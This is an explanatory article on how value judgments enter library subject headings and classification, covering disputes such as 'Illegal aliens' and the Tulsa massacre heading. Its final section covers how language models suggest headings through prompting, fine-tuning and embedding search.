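# Value judgments in AI-generated subject headings, tags and categories

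## How subject classification works and where judgment enters

Subject classification records what a document is about so that people can find it alongside others on the same subject. Libraries classify books, and publishers, archives and research funders do something similar for articles, files and grants. Each item gets a few short labels, such as the phrase *Fast food restaurants* or a number that fixes its place on a shelf. Institutions use these labels to count items by subject. Readers use them to search and browse, so they may never find a poorly labelled document. Trained people have chosen the labels for more than a century, and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now choose them too.

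Libraries that catalog in English mostly take their subject labels from the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH). The list has grown since 1898 to roughly half a million headings. The current edition, the 47th, is based on data from April 2026 (Library of Congress, 2026).

### One book, from the box to the catalog

*Basic Subject Cataloging Using LCSH* (Robare, El-Hoshy and colleagues, 2011), a training manual for library catalogers, uses the 1997 book *Golden Arches East: McDonald's in East Asia* as an exercise. In the book, five anthropologists report on McDonald's restaurants in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Seoul and Japan, largely from conversations with customers.

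Catalogers aren't expected to read the whole book. Robare and colleagues advise scanning the title page, contents, preface, index and jacket for key words and the author's purpose, then writing a sentence that starts "This resource is about". The answer is the book's "aboutness", librarians' term for what a cataloger judges the work to be about before choosing any terms. For *Golden Arches East*, the sentence might name the company, fast food, East Asian manners, or what happens to an American chain once it settles abroad. The Danish information scientist Birger Hjørland, in *Subject (of documents)* (2016), quotes a rule of thumb from the Library of Congress's 2008 manual: a topic gets a heading if it makes up at least 20% of the work.

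The cataloger then has to word the subject using a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of approved terms in which each subject has one name, so "burger joints abroad" would not be allowed. A subject heading is an approved term, often with subdivisions, that a cataloger records to show what a work is about. The catalog of Hong Kong Shue Yan University lists the Chinese translation, 华生 (2015), *金拱向东*, under four headings: *McDonald's Corporation*; *Fast food restaurants—Social aspects—East Asia*; *Globalization—East Asia*; and *East Asia—Social life and customs*. The parts after the dashes are subdivisions, which narrow a heading to an aspect, a place or a period. Catalogers also used to add subdivisions for the form of the work, such as *Periodicals*, but the Library of Congress has decided to stop using them and is rewriting much of its manual as a result.

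Even these four headings do more than copy the book's words. The word "globalization" does not appear in the book's title or chapter titles, which use "transnationalism" and "localization". The heading helps readers who might not think to search for "localization", but it also places a study of how East Asians made McDonald's their own on a list of books about globalization. None of the four headings identifies the study as anthropology.

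Without subject headings, a search depends on whatever words happen to be in the record. The FDLP, the US program that supplies government documents to libraries, explained in a training session that controlled vocabularies are needed because not every title describes the work's topics and not every record has a summary. One example of an uninformative title in the manual by Robare and colleagues is *Above All, Don't Flush!: Adventures in Valorous Living*.

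Each heading has an authority record, the official entry that gives its approved form, rejected synonyms and related terms. The record for *Internet voting*, created in 2003, directs readers who type "Online voting" or "Web voting" to the approved phrase and lists *Electronic voting* as the broader term. It also cites two election websites and a new book on the future of Internet voting that the Library was then cataloging. These sources satisfy the rule of literary warrant, under which headings should follow the terms and topics found in published works. Bullard points out in *Typology of creator objections to subject cataloguing of their works* that LCSH reflects the proportions of published works as well as their terminology. Peoples and topics that publishers neglected will therefore be poorly represented in the list.

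A work can have many headings, but a printed copy can stand in only one spot. Catalogers choose that spot using a classification scheme, which gives each work one place in an ordered set of classes. The University of North Texas shelves *Golden Arches East*, a book of essays edited by James L. Watson, at TX945.5.M33. In the Library of Congress scheme, TX is home economics, and this part of it covers restaurants. Shue Yan gives the 2006 edition the number 338.7616647955, and Loughborough University gives the 1998 printing 338.4716479. Those look like Dewey Decimal numbers, where 338 is the economics of production, with 338.7 for business firms and 338.47 for particular goods and services. Five anthropologists wrote the book, but none of the three libraries keeps it with anthropology. Dewey's editors acknowledged this effect of their system, writing that "it scatters subjects by discipline"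 (quoted in Hjørland).

Free tags have fewer rules than headings or class numbers. Anyone can add one in any words, and two readers may use different words for the same thing. Loughborough's catalog invited readers to tag the book, but nobody had done so.

Another library that buys the book can reuse the finished record instead of describing the work afresh, which librarians call copy cataloging. The practice goes back to at least 1902, when the Library of Congress began distributing catalog cards. It saves a great deal of expert time, but it also means that one person's reading of a book can appear in many catalogs. Because a copied record adds no second opinion, *LCSHBench* (Tang, 2026), a test collection for automatic subject cataloging, includes a book only if at least two different agencies made its records.

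### Four places for a value judgment

Some cataloging errors are obvious to anyone who checks the book. LCSH has separate headings for *Venus (Planet)* and *Venus (Roman deity)*, and a cataloger might mistakenly give a book about the planet's atmosphere the heading for the goddess. When a label involves a value judgment, people can agree on every fact about the book and still disagree about the label. Robare and colleagues discuss *The Big Lie*, a book in which Thierry Meyssan denies that a plane crashed into the Pentagon, though one did. Whether to label the book as a conspiracy theory, or file it with other books on the attack and let readers find out for themselves, depends on what one thinks catalogers owe readers and authors. The manual advises catalogers to "avoid personal value judgments" and to give equal attention to works they disagree with. That advice is reasonable, but it rests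 on a view of what catalogs are for.

Value judgments can enter subject classification when someone decides which concepts get a term, what to call them, where to place them among other concepts, and whether a term applies to a particular work.

The choice of which concepts get headings is the least visible, since readers rarely notice a heading that does not exist. In 2008 the Library of Congress rejected a proposal for *Water scarcity*. Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity*, a study of almost twenty years of rejected headings, quote the reason: the existing heading *Water-supply* "does not require a judgment about the relative abundance of water". Catalogers therefore do not have to make that judgment, but a reader who wants books on shortage has to combine headings or search through everything on supply. Bailund and colleagues, who want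 equity to replace neutrality as the test for new headings, argue that such refusals have kept many concepts related to prejudice out of the vocabulary. Some gaps are not political. The publisher Grey House, in its guidance on the Sears List, another general vocabulary, gives the example of a book on thumb sucking. The list has no heading for the topic and no obvious broader one, since *Child psychology* and *Human behavior* are "none too near".

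The wording of headings draws more attention. LCSH replaced *Cripples* with *Handicapped* and later with *People with disabilities*, and a dispute over the heading *Illegal aliens* reached Congress. In their manual, Robare and colleagues say a heading should follow standard, contemporary American usage and, where the topic is controversial, should be neutral, inclusive or unbiased. These two rules conflict whenever the usual word carries a judgment, and the manual does not rank them.

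A heading's place in the hierarchy can change its meaning even when its name stays the same. Catalogers who proposed *Blackface* put it under the broader term *Racism in popular culture*. Bailund and colleagues recount that the Library accepted the heading but moved it under *Impersonation*, which is in turn under *Acting*, *Comedy* and *Imitation*. A reader who works down the hierarchy from racism will therefore not find it. Classification schemes require the same kind of decision for every book, because each class sits beside others.

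Even when the vocabulary itself is unobjectionable, catalogers must judge how to apply it. The heading *Holocaust denial literature* covers works that play down the Holocaust or assert that it did not occur. A cataloger who went only by the authors' intent, which the Library's manual tells catalogers to consider, would file those works under the Holocaust itself, next to the histories they dispute. To use the denial heading, a cataloger has to decide, title by title, whether a work fits that description. Bullard interviewed writers and other creators about the headings on their own works and collected enough objections to sort them into types.

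### Subjects as judgments made for a purpose

Classification is harder because a book doesn't have a subject in the way it has a page count. In 1968, the American librarian Patrick Wilson used a series of thought experiments to test four ways of identifying a book's subject: asking what the author was trying to do, weighing which element dominates the reader's impression, counting the concepts and references, and working out by rule which parts the whole could not do without. He found that none of these methods settles the subject, and concluded that the notion is indeterminate.

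Hjørland, who recounts the argument, thinks Wilson gave up too early. In his view, the methods fail because they look for the subject inside the document, when people attribute subjects to documents to make certain uses of them easier. If a library for feminist studies buys a book on Napoleon, the book presumably covers women in his time, and the library's readers need a heading that shows this. A general history library doesn't need that heading, so the two libraries can correctly assign different subjects to the same book. In *The Concept of 'Subject' in Information Science*, Hjørland (1992) had already defined a document's subject as its "epistemological potentials", meaning roughly what people could come to know by using it.

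A second case shows that the best label depends on time as well as audience. In 1921 the statistician Ronald Fisher published "Studies in Crop Variation". An agricultural index should file it under crops, as its title suggests. But it belongs to a series that set out methods statisticians used for the rest of the century, so "experimental design" is a far more useful label for later readers. No indexer could have learned that from the title page. Hjørland concludes that a document's subject depends on an evaluation of what the document is good for, and that every label helps some uses at the expense of others. Whoever chooses the label therefore has some power over which uses it helps.

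That last phrase draws on Hope Olson's book *The Power to Name* (2002). Olson examined the founding texts of library cataloging, including Charles Cutter's nineteenth-century rules and Melvil Dewey's classification, and found in them the assumption of a single public with a single language. Topics that fit this supposed public get plain names and central places. Others are treated as exceptions, listed under somebody else's name for them, or left out. Olson argues that a longer or more careful list would not fix this, because the exclusions come from the ambition to speak for everyone. Olson proposes loosening the system at its edges to make room for other ways of naming.

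Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star reached a similar position from outside libraries. Their *Sorting Things Out* (1999) examines the international list of diseases, a scheme for recording nurses' work, and the racial classification of people under apartheid in South Africa. Bowker and Star argue that once a classification works, people stop noticing it and the choices behind it. They also argue that every category unavoidably favors some point of view and silences another, so the people who build such systems should keep their choices open to inspection. Library classification does not have the stakes of apartheid, where a clerk's entry decided where a person could live, but its choices disappear into routine in the same way.

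### The case for predictable terms

Working catalogers have a good reply to much of this. Readers cannot see the cataloger's reasoning and have to guess which word to search for. Cutter held that a subject needs a name on which usage has settled. Robare and colleagues similarly argue that using one heading per topic brings together books whose authors used different words, and that readers can best predict the heading when it is the most widely used term. Consistent patterns also help, since someone who has found *Boating with dogs* can guess at *Boating with cats*. On this view, a slightly dated term on every relevant book serves readers better than an admirable term on half of them, and cross-references in the authority record let readers find the books without knowing or liking the approved term. Changing a heading also costs money because someone must update the old records. Hjørland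 concedes that headings suited to one library's purpose work against the economy of shared records.

The argument is strongest for the wording of headings. It is much weaker where a concept has no heading, because consistency then means only that every library fails to group books on that concept. Agreement among catalogers also doesn't prove them right. The information scientist William Cooper observed in 1969 that indexers who share a bad assumption will be consistently wrong.

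### What a language model can do

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and by repeating the prediction it can write an answer to an instruction in ordinary language. Given a title and a summary, it can state what a book is about, propose headings with their subdivisions and suggest a class number. Tang describes a 2024 study in which Chow, Kao and Li had ChatGPT write subject headings for theses from their titles and abstracts. Tang also describes a system Chow published in 2026 that analyzes the work, filters the candidate topics, checks the headings against the authority file and writes the fields of the record. In Tang's own tests, either the model produces the headings unaided, or a search program first draws a shortlist from about 515,000 approved labels, which a model can then reorder. A model can also draft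 a proposal for a new heading, though the Library of Congress makes the final decision on what enters LCSH. A model restricted to LCSH therefore mainly decides whether a term applies to a work, using names and hierarchies that people settled earlier, while a model that writes free tags also chooses the concepts and the words.

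## What library vocabulary disputes are about

In 1971 the American librarian Sanford Berman published *Prejudices and Antipathies*, a book criticizing the Library of Congress's subject headings for people. While working at a university library in Zambia, Berman had found that the headings included "kaffir", a racial slur in southern Africa. The book proposes a remedy for each of 225 headings, such as a new name, a deletion or a different cross-reference.

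Tignor's *Berman Changes Made to LCSH, 1971-2006* lists many of the disputed headings. *Jewish question* came from the vocabulary of people hostile to Jews. The pattern *Women as ...* treated women in a profession as a curiosity. *Gipsies* had a cross-reference to *Rogues and vagabonds*, an insult that renaming the heading alone would not have removed. Berman wanted the Library to drop *Yellow peril* completely, even as a pointer to a newer term. Durusau's *Contra Berman* (2010) accepts Berman's changes for current practice but not everything he recommended. Without the pointer from *Yellow peril*, a historian of anti-Asian propaganda who searches for that phrase because the propagandists used it will find nothing.

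Tina Gross, a cataloging librarian and campaigner for new headings, recounts in an essay for the American Historical Association (2022) that others had challenged the official headings before Berman. In the 1930s Dorothy Porter, Catherine Latimer and Frances Lydia Yocom wrote their own headings for books by and about Black people because they found the official ones inadequate. The Library deleted *Yellow peril* and *Jewish question* in the 1980s, though Gross finds it hard to trace particular changes directly to the activists. In *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies* (2005), Knowlton traced all of Berman's suggestions and found that the Library had adopted many but not all of them.

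### Naming people: *Illegal aliens*

The best-known dispute since then lasted seven years, from a student's complaint in 2014 to a new heading in 2021. The Library created the heading *Aliens, Illegal* in 1980 and changed it to *Illegal aliens* in 1993. In an account reproduced in Taylor (2016), the Library justified the heading by literary warrant, on the grounds that authors writing about the legal status, work, schooling and health of people living in a country illegally used that phrase.

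In February 2014 Melissa Padilla, a student at Dartmouth College, was looking for sources with the librarian Jill Baron when they saw the heading *Illegal aliens* on book after book. According to *Timeline of “Illegal Aliens” Subject Heading Change Petition* (Baron, Gross and Cornejo Cásares, 2016), a student group then demanded that the college stop using the term, and the college's librarians invited the students to help write a formal proposal to the Library of Congress. In July they asked the Library to replace it with *Undocumented immigrants* and to change four related headings. The Library refused in December, calling *Illegal aliens* "an inherently legal heading" for which it preferred legal terminology.

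The Library later gave two reasons for the refusal. One was that the terms aren't synonyms. Some people living in a country without permission do not intend to immigrate, and many have documents, such as a passport with an expired visa. The other was that the reference works it consults on legal terms, including *Black's Law Dictionary*, used "illegal aliens". The first reason is a good argument against the proposed replacement, but it doesn't show that the existing heading was acceptable.

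In January 2016 the council of the American Library Association voted almost unanimously for a resolution asking the Library of Congress to use *Undocumented immigrants*. The following month the Library's catalogers met with its law librarians and congressional researchers. They again rejected that phrase, but they concluded that "illegal aliens" had become pejorative and noted that the Associated Press had stopped calling people "illegal". They decided that books on the topic would get two headings, *Noncitizens* and *Unauthorized immigration*, so that "unauthorized" described the act instead of the person. *Aliens* would also become *Noncitizens*, partly because readers confused it with extraterrestrials, which had no heading of their own until 2007.

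Representative Diane Black, a Tennessee Republican, soon introduced a bill to keep the old terms. She considered the change another example of political correctness, according to Roll Call's *GOP Lawmaker Takes Aim at Library Over ‘Illegal Alien’* (2016). Black told TheBlaze (2016) that "illegal" was "a perfectly accurate description of the actions they took" to enter the country, and that the Library was ignoring the United States Code and Webster's dictionary. *Library of Congress Releases Page For the Public to Comment* (Price, 2016) reproduces a letter from Senators Ted Cruz and Jeff Sessions and two House members urging the Library to restore the heading.

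In its report on a spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2016) instructed the Library of Congress to keep, where practicable, "certain subject headings that reflect terminology used in title 8", the part of the U.S. Code that covers immigration. An amendment to remove the instruction failed by 24 votes to 25. In the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 5325, Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2017* (2016), Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, objected that Congress had never before legislated on a subject heading. The Library had added 4,934 new headings in 2015.

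Black's claim of accuracy has some merit, since entering a country without permission is against the law. But many people without legal status entered lawfully and overstayed their visas, so a description based on unlawful entry does not fit them. The heading also applied the word "illegal" to the person rather than the act, which is what the students had objected to.

The argument that headings should follow statute is harder to dismiss, because US immigration law uses "alien" throughout. But a catalog describes books and does not apply the law to anyone. In July 2021 the Executive Office for Immigration Review (2021), which runs the US immigration courts, told its staff to write "undocumented noncitizen" or a similar phrase instead of "illegal alien", except when quoting a statute, a court order or another legal text. A later administration can reverse such a memo, and the memo doesn't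 prove the older phrase wrong, but it does show that people who work with immigration statutes every day can quote their terms without adopting them. Libraries outside the United States also use LCSH, and US law is no special authority on what to call migrants in France or Malaysia.

Neither the committee's instruction nor Black's bill became law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* shows, but the Library delayed anyway. It announced a survey in May 2016 and, by Gross's account, said nothing more publicly until November 2021, when dozens of libraries had already replaced the heading in their own catalogs. It then adopted *Noncitizens* and *Illegal immigration*. In *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021), the president of the American Library Association called the old headings "outdated and dehumanizing". Cruz complained of Orwellian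 language control. Gross welcomed the shift from labeling people to labeling actions but saw the return of "illegal" as a concession to members of Congress. Bailund, Croll and colleagues, in *Options for LCSH Noncitizens/Illegal immigration*, noted that catalogers who campaign against biased headings were less enthusiastic about the new headings than some library leaders were.

The change also made books harder to find together, which got less attention than the politics. The Federal Depository Library Program's *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings “Aliens” and “Illegal Aliens”* gives before-and-after records for federal documents. The heading for a report called *Estimating the Legal Status of Foreign-Born People* changed from *Illegal aliens—United States—Statistics* to two headings, *Noncitizens—United States—Statistics* and *Illegal immigration—United States—Statistics*. *Noncitizens*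 also covers tourists and foreign students, and *Illegal immigration* covers border policy, so a reader interested in the people themselves has to look for records that have both headings. A single replacement such as *Undocumented immigrants* would have avoided this, but the Library had rejected it as inexact. A committee of the American Library Association suggested using it where it fitted and choosing more specific terms for people who were not immigrants. That would have kept most of the books together, but catalogers would have had to review the rest one by one.

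### Describing events: Tulsa and the wartime removal of Japanese Americans

In 1921 white residents of Tulsa, Oklahoma, attacked and burned a Black neighborhood. *Library of Congress Changes Subject Heading of the Tulsa Race Riot*, in the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, reports that private airplanes dropped incendiary devices, more than 10,000 Black residents lost their homes, and by some estimates 300 people died. It argues that the established name, "race riot", implied that African Americans had committed much of the violence. At the least, the name leaves unclear who attacked whom, which is the most important fact about the event.

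In the summer of 2020, librarians at the University of Oklahoma set out to change "riot" to "massacre" in the heading. They researched current usage across several disciplines and media and collected precedents for similar changes (News On 6, *OU Librarians Ask Library Of Congress To Update Listing*, 2020). The commission the state legislature appointed to investigate the events had dropped the word "riot" two years earlier. According to public radio station KGOU, the librarians had to show that "massacre" was both more widely used and more accurate. The Library of Congress agreed to the change, and *Library of Congress Accepts University of Oklahoma Libraries’ Proposal* (Price, 2021) carried the university's announcement in March 2021.

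Those two tests can give different answers. "Massacre" described the event as well in 1950 as it did in 2020, but a proposal to adopt the word in 1950 would probably have failed the usage test. Literary warrant was a respectable basis for *Tulsa Race Riot* for decades, and it supported replacing that heading only after usage in the literature had changed.

A defender of the old heading could also point out that many readers learned of the event as the "Tulsa race riot" and will search for that name. Cross-references largely solve this problem, but only if the library's software uses them. When the Library made a similar change for the 1919 killings of Black residents around Elaine, Arkansas, it kept "Elaine Race Riot" as a cross-reference, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

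"Massacre" assigns responsibility and condemns the act, so it is not more neutral than "riot". The case for it is that it better describes what happened. A cataloger who insisted on a word without any judgment would have to pick something like "events", which would give readers almost no information.

The opposite danger is a mild word for a harsh act. Until recently, the heading for the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast during the Second World War was *Japanese Americans—Evacuation and relocation, 1942–1945*. People normally evacuate an area for their own safety, but the government removed these families because it claimed they were a danger to others. A defender of the heading could reply that it followed official usage, since the Army called the removal an evacuation and the agency that ran the camps was the War Relocation Authority. A defender could add that decades of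 books adopted these terms and that researchers need them to look through government archives.

The Library changed the middle of the heading to *Forced removal and internment*. "Forced removal" is plain enough, but "internment" is a compromise. In the law of war it means detaining enemy nationals, and about two-thirds of the people in the camps were US citizens, so many historians and community groups prefer "incarceration". It is fair to doubt here too whether new terms are more neutral than old ones, although the new heading is far closer to what the government did.

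### Placement: religion and homosexuality in Dewey

The Dewey Decimal Classification gives religion the numbers from 200 to 299, in ten divisions. Seven of them, from 220 for the Bible to 280 for denominations, belong to Christianity. One division, 290, originally for "other" religions, holds the rest, with Judaism at 296 and Islam at 297. None of the names is offensive, but because the space is divided so unequally, a book on Christian worship gets a short number while a comparable book on Islam gets a longer one.

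The original reason was literary warrant. Melvil Dewey devised the scheme in the 1870s for an American college library, where most books on religion were about Christianity, so equal divisions would have left much of the shelf empty. Many libraries outside the United States now use the scheme, and that reason does not justify its design for a library in Cairo or Delhi.

The work involved in a change is a much better reason for keeping the current scheme here than it was for *Illegal aliens*. All the numbers are taken, so giving Islam its own division would mean clearing one that is in use. Libraries would then have to relabel and move the books, and until they had all done so, the same number would mean different things in different libraries. Dewey's editors allow a library to give the short numbers to another religion, but that library has to do the extra work itself and can no longer copy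 other libraries' numbers without checking them.

Subject headings have had a similar imbalance that took much less work to fix. Until 2006, LCSH used plain *God* for the Christian deity and added the name of the religion in parentheses for others. A reader could have concluded that the Christian God was the normal case, though no cataloger had to write that down. That year the Library of Congress changed the heading to *God (Christianity)*.

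Dewey's placement of homosexuality was a more direct judgment. The editors first gave the topic a place in 1932, under mental derangements and abnormal psychology. Later editions added places among the social sciences, and the main one is now 306.76, with sexual orientation and sexual relations. Doctors in 1932 wrote about homosexuality as an illness, and the American Psychiatric Association kept it on its list of mental disorders until 1973, so literary warrant and medical authority both supported the editors. But a cataloger who looked up the topic for a social history or a defense of gay people was directed to shelve it with the psychiatric literature, which applied the doctors' conclusion to books whose authors rejected it.

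### Grouping: *Indians of North America*

In the heading *Indians of North America*, both the name and the grouping are disputed. The heading puts hundreds of nations, with different languages and histories, under one name that came from a European mistake about geography. Because "Indians" was already in use, LCSH calls people from India *East Indians*. Gross listed both among the disputed headings still in use in 2022.

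In *Comparing the Cataloguing of Indigenous Scholarships*, Lee, Bullard and Dupont measured how much such headings are still used. They took 1,091 headings relating to Indigenous peoples, for which archivists in Manitoba had proposed alternatives, and searched for each one in WorldCat, a catalog that combines the records of thousands of libraries. They kept only titles published or republished between 2015 and 2021. About an eighth of the headings returned no titles, none in English, or only government documents. Most of the others returned between 5 and 5,000 titles; *Indian gays*, for example, appeared on 45 books.

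These numbers show that the headings remain active, but not what share of Indigenous-related books carry them, because the researchers searched only for headings they already considered outdated. Heavy use is also to be expected, since catalogers who follow LCSH have no other term to choose. Lee and colleagues illustrate the result with two guides, one by Chelsea Vowel and one by Gregory Younging, that advise writers to avoid "Indian" except in references to laws such as Canada's Indian Act. The Library's record for one of those guides begins with *Indians of North America—Canada*.

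Supporters of the old heading can argue that it keeps a large literature together under a phrase that readers and catalogers know, and that "Indian" is still a term in American and Canadian law. The legal argument holds for books about the law but is weak for cookbooks and poetry. The ambiguity of "Indian" weakens the argument about keeping books together. A search for *Indians—Food* returned nearly 1,000 results, and Lee and colleagues found books on the cuisine of India among those on Indigenous food. The amount of work is a more serious obstacle to changing the heading, since over a thousand headings need revising before anyone can update the records that contain them.

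The grouping is also a problem, and a new name would not solve it. *Ojibwa Indians*, for instance, sometimes serves as a blanket term for the Anishinaabe, who include more than a dozen distinct nations and language groups. Changing "Indians" to "peoples" would still leave them all under one nation's name.

### What creators object to

Bullard interviewed 50 authors, editors and artists across two studies. The first covered Indigenous topics in 36 interviews, and the second covered works in a community library for LGBTQ readers in 12. Interviewees objected to the original headings in all 36 interviews in the first study and in seven of the 12 in the second.

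Some objections were to the wrong level of detail, such as a "19th century" subdivision on a book that continued into the twentieth. Others were to terms that the creators' own fields had abandoned. The most serious involved headings that hid a conflict. A book about contested land claims had the subdivision *Land tenure*, and a book on racial segregation in hospitals had *Hospital bed capacity*. Both headings name topics the books discuss but omit the reason the books were written. The heading *Metis—Quebec* appeared on a book by Darryl Leroux that disputes claims to a distinct Quebec Métis identity. Leroux worried that readers would take the heading as confirmation that the identity exists.

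The figures do not describe library catalogs in general, because Bullard chose topics on which earlier critics had already found LCSH weak, and only 38 of the 107 creators approached for the first study agreed to take part. How the interviewers showed the headings probably mattered too. Creators in the first study saw at least two versions of their record side by side, while those in the second saw only one. Bullard suspects that this explains much of the difference between the studies, because a single record looks inevitable to people who don't know how catalogers work, and a second version shows them that the cataloger had a choice.

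Half of the interviews in the first study also contained objections to the alternative record, which used terms from Indigenous-centered vocabularies. A common complaint was that *Indigenous peoples* was too abstract when it just replaced *Indians of North America*. These objections are the best evidence in any of these disputes for doubting replacement terms. They don't support the old heading much, though, because the creators usually wanted the name of a particular nation, and one participant thought "just about anything is better than 'Indian'".

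### Omission: what the record leaves out

Creators in Bullard's first study also said that headings for governments and settlers were missing. When a book was about dealings between Indigenous peoples and the state, the record often named only the Indigenous peoples, even when the author had mainly examined Canadian laws and politicians. Bullard calls this "colonial innocence". Such an omission is hard to notice without knowing the book, because every heading on the record may be correct.

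The best measurements of what subject headings omit come from picture books. *Drag Storytimes and Bibliographic Invisibility* (Barriage, Strickland Bloch and Kitzie, 2024) examines 101 books that drag performers had read to children in public libraries. It compares the Library of Congress's headings with the most popular tags on LibraryThing, a website where readers label their own books, and sorts the labels into explicit ones, such as *Gay parents*, vague ones, such as "inclusion", and ones unrelated to identity.

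| Books with | Number of books | Explicit Library of Congress heading | Explicit LibraryThing tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LGBTQ lead character | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| An LGBTQ character in a lesser role | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| A queer subtext | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A lead character of color | 15 | 4 | 3 |

The Library's catalogers usually named an LGBTQ identity when it belonged to the main character. They gave vague headings to all six books where the identity was only implied, including *BunnyBear*, Andrea Loney's story about a bear who feels more like a rabbit. But both the catalogers and the readers left most lead characters of color without an explicit heading for race, so it is hard to blame the omissions on the professional rules or the approved vocabulary alone.

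Catalogers can reasonably defend many of the omissions. A character in the background of one page falls far short of the Library's 20% rule of thumb, and counting such characters can make a category very broad. In the study, more than half of the books had a character with a disability, developmental difference or chronic illness, but nearly all of those books included someone who wears glasses. The sample of queer-subtext books is also tiny, and readers have to interpret a story to find its subtext. The defense is weaker for lead characters, who appear on nearly every page.

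Barriage and colleagues also raise a reason to leave some books unlabeled. People who want libraries to remove books with LGBTQ characters or characters of color can search by subject as easily as parents who want to borrow them. A child exploring an identity in private may also prefer a book whose catalog record doesn't mention it. Leaving the heading off has real benefits in both cases, but a family searching for such a book will miss it and have no way of knowing that the heading was omitted for discretion. Whether catalogers add the heading or leave it off, they are deciding which of these readers matters more.

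Sometimes the vocabulary has no heading for a subject. Mendell and Sarles found in 2010 that LCSH had no term for people conceived with donated eggs or sperm (cited in Barriage and colleagues).

### Official terms that take a side

In nearly all of these disputes, the old term had the support of an authority, such as a law dictionary, the Army or the psychiatric profession. Catalogers who used it were following the rules, and they were usually right that it was the official term. Critics could accept both points and still object, because the official term reflected one party's view of the matter.

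The Library was unusually open about this in the case of the Armenian genocide. Campaigners had long asked it to change the heading *Armenian massacres, 1915–1923*, and renewed the request after both houses of Congress passed resolutions recognizing the genocide. As Gross recounts for the American Historical Association, the Library replied that it "defers to the President and the State Department on the terminology" and so would not use the word "genocide". It changed the heading to *Armenian genocide, 1915–1923* after a group of members of Congress asked it to. Deferring to an official spares catalogers from judging the history themselves, but the State Department had avoided "genocide" largely to protect relations with Turkey, which denies that one took place. For years, every library that copied the heading repeated that diplomatic choice to its readers. The same kind of deference became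 an issue again in 2025, when the president renamed the Gulf of Mexico.

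## How a language model picks a heading and what it inherits

A library that copies another library's record also copies the choices in it, including any that catalogers have since abandoned. Software that suggests headings can pass on old choices too. A model inherits a choice when it reproduces one already present in its training data, its source records or its vocabulary. Which of these has the most influence depends largely on the system's design.

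Developers have tried four designs. A model can write headings unaided, or a program can search the list of approved headings, borrow headings from similar books, or check a proposed heading against the official file or the rules. Working systems often combine these designs, which makes it hard to tell afterwards where a particular term came from.

### Writing headings from a title and summary

In the simplest design, a user gives the model a book's title and summary and asks for headings. In *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis*, Liu, Thomale and colleagues (2025) told the model it was an assistant predicting Library of Congress headings for books and asked for comma-separated labels. The model has no list of approved terms, so every term comes from the training data or the summary.

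Tang points out that the correct headings for real published books are already in the public catalogs that models train on, so a model may reproduce a heading because some catalog gives it to that book. Ordinary prose makes up far more of a model's training text, though, and its headings draw on both. For *Museum Rhetoric*, a book on civic identity in national spaces, the library record has *Museums*, *National museums*, *Rhetoric*, *Nationalism* and *Cultural property*. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 proposed "Museums" and "Rhetoric", but also "Identity formation", "National identity", "Cultural heritage" and five others, which sound like phrases from an abstract. "National identity" and *Nationalism* may cover the same pages, but *Nationalism* is much less flattering, and nobody decided that the model should produce the milder phrase.

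Past records can also determine how many headings a book gets. Without a limit, Llama averaged almost 15 terms a book, while Tang found that catalogers at Columbia, Harvard and Princeton average fewer than three. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small statistical model on records from the University of North Texas to predict the number of headings from a title and abstract. When they put the predicted number in the prompt, Llama's average fell to 3.14.

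Much of what disappeared was irrelevant, but a low limit also favors a book's most obvious subjects. Liu and colleagues use a book about museums in China to illustrate prompting in several rounds. The first round might give "Anthropology" and "China", while "Colonial influence" appears only in the second, when the prompt asks for different aspects. A system that stopped at two headings would leave colonialism out of the catalog record, even though nobody had judged it unimportant.

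Builders can also give a model past indexing choices directly. In *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5*, Kluge and Kähler (2025) of the German National Library gave several models sample records that people had indexed and asked for similar keywords for new records. A program at the library then matched the keywords to an approved vocabulary and combined the models' votes. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama, continuing its training on 76,160 of the Texas records. Both methods give human indexing more weight relative to general text. The model's output should look more like proper headings, and more like the headings of the institution that supplied the records.

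### Searching the approved headings by meaning

A short vocabulary fits in the prompt. Tang and Jiang (2025), in *Better Recommendations*, describe a study by Zhang, Wu and Zhang that gave GPT-3.5 a list of Australian and New Zealand research categories and had it choose. Half a million headings are too many for that, so builders first cut the list down with embeddings. An embedding is a row of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar rows. The program computes one row for the book's description and one for every heading, then measures how close they are, usually by cosine similarity:

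cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²))

The top of the fraction is large when both rows have high numbers in the same places. The bottom divides by the lengths of the rows, so only their direction affects the result. A result of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a book about towns running out of water has the row (2, 2, 1). The heading *Water-supply* has (2, 1, 2), *Droughts* has (−1, 2, 2) and *Rhetoric* has (1, −2, 2). Each row has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. *Water-supply* scores (4 + 2 + 2) / 9, or 0.89. *Droughts* scores (−2 + 4 + 2) / 9, or 0.44, and *Rhetoric* scores 0. The program therefore puts *Water-supply* first.

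A heading *Water scarcity* with the row (4, 4, 2) would score exactly 1. But the Library of Congress rejected that heading in 2008, so it is not on the list and the search cannot return it. The score of 0.89 looks like a good match, so a cataloger could not tell from the output that a concept is missing.

In Tang's procedure, the first search draws up to 200 candidates. A slower program and then a language model can reorder them, and a last step selects the few headings for the record. The later steps can't recover a heading that the first search missed. Many correct headings were never on the approved list because catalogers assemble them from parts by rule. For Tang's test books, the list contained only 41% of the catalogers' full headings, though it had the base term, without subdivisions, for 85%. This design therefore leaves many subdivisions to another step or drops them.

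The vocabulary supplies the headings, but which ones count as close depends on the embedding model, which was trained on other text. Tang took a small embedding model and trained it further on pairs of books and catalogers' headings. The average share of findable headings that appeared among the first 200 candidates rose from 0.407 to 0.659. The books and the vocabulary were the same, so past catalogers can influence even a search that doesn't use their records.

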